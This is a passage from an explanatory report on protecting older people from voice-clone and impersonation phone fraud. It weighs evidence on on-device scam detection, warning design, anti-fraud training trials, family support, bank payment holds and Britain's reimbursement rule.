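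Published accuracy figures are scarce. Google gives none for Scam Detection and warns that it is "not 100% accurate". LG Uplus, a South Korean phone company, trained its software on real fraud calls from the police and reports 95 percent accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month. Accuracy alone means little when fraud is rare. If one call in 1,000 were fraudulent, a program that never raised an alert would be 99.9 percent accurate.

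LG Uplus's two figures, 95 percent and 5,500 alerts a month, are also hard to reconcile if 5 percent is the false-alarm rate. At that rate, about 110,000 honest calls a month would be enough to produce all 5,500 alerts, and that is very few calls for a company with millions of customers. The working system probably raises far fewer false alarms than the 95 percent figure suggests, or checks only some calls. GSMA does not report how many of the 5,500 alerts were actually fraud.

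Scam Detection is also limited by language. The Tech Outlook reports that the Samsung version began with English in the US only, so it would not have protected a Vietnamese speaker in Texas from a fraudster speaking Vietnamese. The later expansion to Japan and other countries implies more languages, but Google lists the feature by country rather than by language.

### "Being wiretapped"

A phone that analyses conversations intrudes on privacy, which Google tries to limit by doing all the processing on the phone. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the phone does not store the conversation, the feature is off until the owner turns it on, and it never runs on calls with contacts. The other person hears a beep at the start and every few minutes, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, but can opt out only by hanging up.

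Processing data on the phone itself does not reassure everyone. For *I know my data doesn't leave my phone*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) put a prototype fraud detector on the phones of 30 South Koreans aged 19 to 53 and interviewed them. For half the participants, the app actually ran its AI programs during three ten-minute calls. It analysed a stored clip rather than the live call, because Android does not let outside apps record calls. This restriction also limits who can build such a tool.

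Five people raised privacy concerns even after the researchers had explained that nothing left the phone. One said it might feel like "being wiretapped". Park and colleagues treat this as a sign that people misunderstand the technology. That seems only partly right, because another of the five described the process correctly and still did not want it. People can understand how a program transcribes their private calls and still dislike it.

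The clearer misperception was about their own risk. Thirteen of the 30 participants were confident that they would not fall for a fraud call because they were young, and five said outright that they would not use the app themselves. Seventeen would recommend it to others, such as their parents. Young people complied about as often as anyone else in the experiments described earlier, so those who were confident may be leaving themselves unprotected.

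The app's detector classified 94.2 percent of test transcripts correctly. Those transcripts came from the same collections as its training data, and the legitimate ones were complaint calls, so the figure doesn't show how the detector would classify a call from a daughter asking her father for rent money. The prototype's speech recogniser got 14.7 percent of words wrong in real fraud calls. Running both programs used about 41 percent of the processor on a 2017 Samsung phone and warmed it by nearly 16°C, although participants hardly noticed the load on their own phones.

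### Who gets the alert?

Scam Detection needs a fairly recent phone. Google's help page lists the Pixel 6 and later in the US but the Pixel 9 and later elsewhere. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands*, found signs in the app's code that Xiaomi phones may get it next. An older person with a landline gets nothing from any of this, and one with a cheap or inherited mobile probably gets very little. Bell's approach reaches more people because it runs on the network, but it checks only the number, not the conversation.

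The feature is also off by default, so somebody has to find the setting, which may be hardest for the people who most need it.

Suppose a grandmother has a suitable phone with everything switched on. What happens next depends on which number the fraudster displays.

- If the cloned grandson calls from an unknown number, Scam Detection can run, but he may speak for only a few seconds.
- If the call displays the grandson's real number, Scam Detection stays off because he is a contact. Fake call detection covers this gap. Google describes it as a silent handshake, in which the contact's phone confirms that it is placing the call. It needs the grandson to use Google's phone app too, so it can't confirm calls from an iPhone.
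- When the "lawyer" rings from an unknown number, Scam Detection has its best chance, because he talks for longer and has to ask for the money.

Sharma reports that Google's fake call detection has flagged more than a million calls since June 2026. Google has not published how many were false alarms.

An alert also has to get through to a person who is holding the phone to one ear. On Samsung phones, sound and vibration prompt the owner to look at the screen, according to 9to5Google's *Scam Detection comes to Samsung's S26 Phone app*. Someone who takes the call through Bluetooth hearing aids may have left the phone on the table and not feel it vibrate. A person with a cochlear implant, who already has more trouble than most recognising a cloned voice, may be unable to separate a warning tone from the speech. A blind person can't read the message without a screen reader, which talks over the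 caller.

Spoken warnings are an alternative. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers placed simulated fraud calls to 36 blind and 36 sighted people. Some heard a warning before the message and others didn't. Only two people pressed 1 as the caller asked, one because of trouble with a screen reader and the other to waste the scammer's time. Nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1, so the experiment can't show that warnings prevented anything. Participants did like warnings that explained the scam.

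Warnings are harder to design for people who are frightened. Google reports that an IT professional in California hung up on a fake bank call after an alert, but companies choose which success stories to publish. A scammer posing as a lawyer can also tell a grandmother in advance that her phone may show a warning because the court is monitoring the line. Even someone who notices the warning may not refuse the caller's request.

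The wording of an alert may therefore matter. In the earlier chatbot experiment, labelling the bot as AI had no effect, but stating its purpose halved its influence. By analogy, "This caller wants you to send cash. Hang up and ring your grandson" should work better than "This voice may be AI", though nobody appears to have compared the two on the phone. Bhatti and colleagues suggest adding delays and prompts to verify the caller, to give people time to doubt their first impression.

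Some newer protections do not depend on persuading the person. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a feature that checks with a participating bank's app whether the bank really placed a call, and ends the call if it did not. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, because the phone does not have to estimate how likely the call is to be a scam. Android also stops people from changing certain security settings during calls with unknown numbers, which blocks a fraudster who wants control of the phone.

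Neither measure would help a grandmother who is about to hand an envelope of cash to a courier. *OnGuardAI launches app to flag scam calls in real time* (Nichols, 2026) describes a Montreal company's app meant for that situation, which alerts an older person's family during the call. The company says it keeps no recordings or transcripts, but the relatives still learn about a call the older person may have wanted to keep private.

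## Do training, family support and payment delays reduce losses?

People who get a phone alert must still decide what to do while frightened, and many people will never get an alert. Training is meant to prepare people before a call. Relatives and friends can help during the call, and a bank can step in after the victim has agreed to pay.

### Training the ear or training the response

Listening practice helped little in the experiments described earlier, and better voice software will reduce any gains. Training people to handle a request does not depend on recognizing a fake voice. Someone who never pays on the day a caller asks will refuse both a voice clone and a human impostor, and if the caller really is a grandson, a call to the family will confirm it.

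The formula for expected loss shows how much more this second kind of training could save. Suppose a cloned voice convinces 80 percent of listeners, 30 percent of those it convinces pay, and 20 percent of the others pay too (illustrative figures). The share who pay is

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

Training that halved the share of people who believe the voice would reduce this only to 0.24, compared with 0.14 if it halved both chances of paying.

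Training may not make people better at recognising fraud. *Spot the Scam* (2026) tested lessons on fraudulent emails with younger and older adults. The lessons made people more cautious but no better at telling fraudulent emails from genuine ones. The added caution is useful if it leads people to check every request for money, which takes a few minutes, but less useful if they stop answering unknown callers altogether.

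### ROLESafe

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tested a programme called ROLESafe with 144 people at a community centre in China. All were 50 or over, and more than half were in their fifties. Everyone first read about the warning signs of investment fraud and health-product fraud, such as a promise of high returns at low risk. The researchers then assigned people at random to four groups:

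- 33 "experiencers" chatted by text with a language model that played a scammer.
- 40 "helpers" tried to talk a potential victim, also played by the model, out of being deceived.
- 35 "observers" read finished scam conversations.
- 36 people in a control group did nothing more.

Afterwards, each person read two new fraud conversations and picked out the warning signs from a list of six, three of which were present. Correct choices raised the score and wrong ones lowered it only mildly, so someone who ticked all six would still have scored 0.67 out of 1.

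Helpers and experiencers did better than the control group, but observers did not reliably. Helpers had the highest average, likely in part because they saw more of the fraud. All three warning signs came up in 90 percent of the helpers' conversations but in only 35 percent of the experiencers', mostly because experiencers lost interest or broke off. Breaking off early is the right response on a real call, but here it left people with less practice.

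About a month later, 84 people came back for another test, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically reliable. The trained groups' scores had barely changed, while the control group's had risen slightly. With only 17 people left in two of the groups, the follow-up could easily have missed a lasting benefit.

ROLESafe's results are encouraging for teaching people to notice manipulation, but the experiment differed considerably from a fraud call. Participants typed at their own pace, and they had to label a conversation, not refuse a caller. Every test conversation was fraudulent, so the experiment can't show whether trained people would also have suspected honest ones.

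### How long do the lessons last?

Few trials follow people for more than a few weeks, and even fewer observe what they do when a real fraudster contacts them. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), conducted with the US Postal Inspection Service, did both. *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022) and *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested brief lessons with large samples. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) summarises two older trials conducted by phone, by the AARP Foundation (2003) and Scheibe and colleagues (2014).

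| Trial | Lesson | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AARP Foundation, 119 people on fraudsters' call lists | Warning call from a volunteer | Response to a sham sales call | Fewer yielded, within five days |
| Scheibe and colleagues, 895 past victims | Warning call from a volunteer | Response to a sham fraud | Fewer yielded, two or four weeks later |
| Burke and colleagues, 2,600 US adults | Short video or text | Interest in fraudulent investments | Lasted at least six months, with a reminder after three |
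| Roy and colleagues, 3,000 people in India | 15-minute phone game | Judging scam and genuine scenarios | Better than videos and tips, and still present after 21 days |
| Langton and colleagues, 2,253 past victims of mail fraud | Letters | Replies to real scam mail | Five percentage points fewer repeat victims over four months |

Langton and colleagues' result is the most convincing because real criminals sent the later scams. But people can put a letter aside and think about it, which a caller does not allow. The two older phone trials are closer to a fraud call, but neither lasted more than a month.

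Scheibe and colleagues warned some people about the fraud they later simulated and others about a different one. The matching warning led more people to refuse outright, but its effect seemed to fade, while the other warning's effect did not. This is a reason to teach the pattern of a fraud (urgency, secrecy, an odd way to pay) as well as the latest script. Specialists interviewed or surveyed for *Practitioner perspectives on what works in preventing fraud against older adults* (2026) rated highly specific education among the most effective methods. The two findings can be consistent if specific warnings are repeated often enough.

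Roy and colleagues' game taught such patterns, but players also grew more suspicious of genuine offers, such as cashback. After 21 days, this extra suspicion had faded and players were still better at recognising scams. But the researchers did not retest the group that had played an unrelated game, so the later results have no untrained group for comparison.

Mass warnings look much less effective. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent customers over 40 a message telling them to hang up on anyone who asked for their login code. Jensen and colleagues compared fraud among older and younger customers before and after the message and found no significant effect, although 149 of the 247 frauds in their data happened by phone. Many customers may never have read the message. An anti-fraud expert at the bank also said there was "something weird" about a bank telling people not to trust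 callers who say they are from a bank.

None of these trials appears to have focused on people with diagnosed dementia. *Ability to Detect Digital Risks* reports that a course helped older adults, whether or not they were at risk of dementia, but mainly to spot misinformation.

### Grandchildren, spouses and friends

In early 2025, LaRubbio and colleagues held six focus groups on deepfake scams with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. Many relied on younger relatives for advice, which was often to let unknown callers leave a message. Some who did so had missed time-sensitive medical calls.

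Others checked with the family or used knowledge that a stranger would lack. One woman told a caller posing as her grandson that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. LaRubbio and colleagues point out that such questions protect only people who already suspect something.

The researchers want schools to teach children how to protect their grandparents, for example by agreeing a code word. Grandchildren also have a reason to help because the fraud misuses their voices. But people in the focus groups only described what they did, which doesn't show whether it prevented losses. The residents who took part also had neighbours down the corridor and grandchildren who gave them advice, so they were not the most isolated older people.

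A second person helps most by checking facts. In focus groups that Lam and colleagues ran in Hong Kong, one participant took a call from a supposed son whose voice sounded right and passed the phone to his wife, who also thought the voice was very similar. Another participant called a younger son, who phoned his brother abroad and found him safe, a check that would have worked however good the imitation was.

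Two-thirds of the Hong Kong participants did not live with their children, so friends also mattered. Some belonged to a police scheme in which older volunteers teach their peers to avoid fraud. Older people may also find it easier to tell a friend their own age about an embarrassing call than to tell a son who might take over their bank account.

### When the helper is a relative who steals

Family help reduces privacy. A daughter who can see all her mother's payments can also see gifts to her brother, bets and spending on a new boyfriend. Deng and colleagues note that older people in China often resist relatives' help or hide their situation, which delays help when a fraud begins.

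Some relatives commit financial abuse themselves. In the National Elder Mistreatment Study, a 2008 phone survey of nearly 5,800 Americans aged 60 and over, about 5 percent reported financial abuse by a family member. Joint accounts and powers of attorney, which families often set up for protection, let a dishonest relative take money directly.

American brokers must ask customers to name a trusted contact, someone the firm can call if it suspects exploitation or can't reach the customer. Naming a contact doesn't let that person trade, withdraw money or otherwise access the account. If the broker suspects the contact of exploitation, it doesn't have to tell them about a hold on a payment. This arrangement suits many families better than shared control, because the customer chooses the contact and can change the choice later. It still depends on the firm noticing a problem and the contact answering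 the phone.

### Why a delay can work after the victim has agreed to pay

A family-emergency fraud has to be completed before the victim speaks to the relative who is supposedly in trouble. Sharon Brightwell discovered the fraud when she spoke to her daughter, and Deborah Del Mastro did when she rang her own daughter after five hours. Neither had to recognise a fake voice or stand up to the caller. If the money had still been at the bank, they could have cancelled the payment.

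How much a hold saves depends on how soon the truth comes out. Let $m$ be the time by which half of the victims have found out. If their chance of finding out stays the same from hour to hour, a hold of length $h$ would give this share of them time to cancel:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{h/m}$$

If half of the victims of fake emergencies find out within a day, a three-day hold would save about 88 percent of them. Victims of investment fraud may take up to 18 months on average to report it, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator. If 18 months were the median time to discovery, a three-day hold would save fewer than 1 percent of them.

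The real share would be lower in both cases, because a gang can keep ringing and tell the victim what to say to the bank. But the gang then has to keep up the deception for days, and each extra call gives a neighbour another chance to ask what is wrong.

### Holds, limits and cash

British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the next working day. Since October 2024, they have been able to hold one for up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They must tell the customer and cover any charges that the delay causes. American brokers who suspect exploitation can hold payments for at least 15 working days if the customer is 65 or over, or is a younger adult who cannot protect their own interests.

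A daily transfer limit set by the customer works even when nobody suspects fraud, because it keeps a single call from emptying the account. Raising the limit must take time, or the caller will talk the customer through it. Several banks in Singapore also let customers lock part of their savings against online transfers.

None of this stops a courier from collecting cash that is already in the house. If the victim has to withdraw the cash first, a bank clerk can ask why. In Britain, branch staff can call the police if a customer seems to be acting on a fraudster's instructions. The specialists in the practitioner study also rated trained bank and care staff among the most effective protections. But no published trial appears to have separately measured how much money is saved by holds, limits or questions at the counter.

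### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money by domestic transfer. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country requires this. The sending and receiving banks split the repayment equally, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The sending bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if it judges the customer vulnerable.

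The rule repays victims, and it also gives both banks a reason to stop the payment. Receiving banks had previously had little to lose when a fraudster opened an account with them. Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rule with 2023:

| | 2023 | First year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses repaid | 54% | 65% |

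Frontier Economics estimates that losses fell by 21 percent, or £73 million a year, after adjusting for the season. It also estimates that the rule costs banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention and administration. Their total repayments did not change, because they repaid a larger share of smaller losses.

The rule probably caused part of the fall, but the evidence is not decisive because the rule applied to every bank at once. Frontier Economics' main argument is that the banks with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud, relative to their size, cut it by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23 percent. Some of that would have happened anyway, since a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one. Banks also told the evaluators that the rule had driven or sped up their investments.

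Other figures seem to show the opposite. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, shows that losses to this kind of fraud rose by 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million. UK Finance counts cases when banks close them, so many of the 2025 cases began before the rule. Losses to investment fraud, the slowest type to surface, rose by 40 percent to £221.5 million, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. That rise accounts for more than two-thirds of the total increase. Losses to impersonation fraud, the category closest to the calls described here, fell by 12 percent.

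Some criminals have probably moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, an increase about half the size of the £73 million fall. UK Finance argues that reimbursement matters but does not stop fraud, and it wants stronger duties for the online platforms where much of it starts. Banks have an interest in shifting the cost, but a duty on platforms would reach fraud that banks see only when the victim makes a payment.

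The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) says that victims got back 88 percent of their losses, or £316 million, in the rule's first 18 months. That share is higher than 65 percent because it covers only claims that banks accept as eligible. Individual banks identified customers as vulnerable in 2 to 38 percent of claims, so whether a person with dementia gets the extra protection may depend on her bank.

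### Does repayment make people careless?

Economists call this risk moral hazard, and so far there is little sign of it. Banks rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had taken too little care, and Frontier Economics found that confirmed false claims made up 0.5 percent of claims by value.

Neither figure settles whether the refund rule makes people careless. Banks told the evaluators that carelessness is hard to prove, and a few suspect more false claims than they can confirm. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule, and the rest can't have become careless because of it. The effect could appear as more people learn about the rule. It seems unlikely to be large for family-emergency calls, since a grandmother who thinks her grandson is in jail is not thinking about a refund. Repayment also doesn't undo the fright or the shame. In a survey that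 Frontier Economics cites, 85 percent of victims reported long-term effects.

### Honest payments and the right to decide

Most payments are honest, so careless holds would do a lot of harm. At the British rate of £116 of fraud per £1 million, holding every transfer would delay about £8,600 of honest money for each pound of fraud. If banks could hold only 1 percent of payments by value, and those payments contained 80 percent of the fraud, the figure would fall to about £107, but many house deposits and school fees would still be delayed. Frontier Economics found more friction for riskier payments but limited evidence of wider harm, and the use of bank transfers kept growing. Customers could avoid much of the trouble by telling the bank about large payments in advance.

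A harder objection is that payment holds are paternalistic. Adults have the right to spend their money foolishly, and a bank that questions an 80-year-old about a payment it would allow from a 40-year-old treats age as incapacity. The experiments on resistance give little support for doing so, because age alone poorly predicted who gave in. Holds should depend on the payment (a new recipient, an unusual sum, a customer still on the phone), not the customer's age. A short hold also leaves the final decision with the customer.

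Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. The police can do this if they reasonably believe the person is about to send money to a fraudster and cannot talk the person out of it. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The person can still ask for money for living costs and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. There appears to be no published evaluation of how much money the orders have saved.

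Such an order can help people whom a three-day hold would not, such as a man who has believed in an online fiancée for a year and dismisses every warning. But it also lets the state overrule a competent adult about his own savings, and the police will sometimes mistake a real relationship for a scam. An appeal to a judge would be a better safeguard than an appeal within the police.

Limits that people set for themselves avoid most of this conflict. A woman who calmly decides that no more than £500 a day can leave her account is using her own judgement to restrict what she might later do in fear. Banks could offer such limits to every customer who opens an account, before anyone has reason to think them vulnerable.
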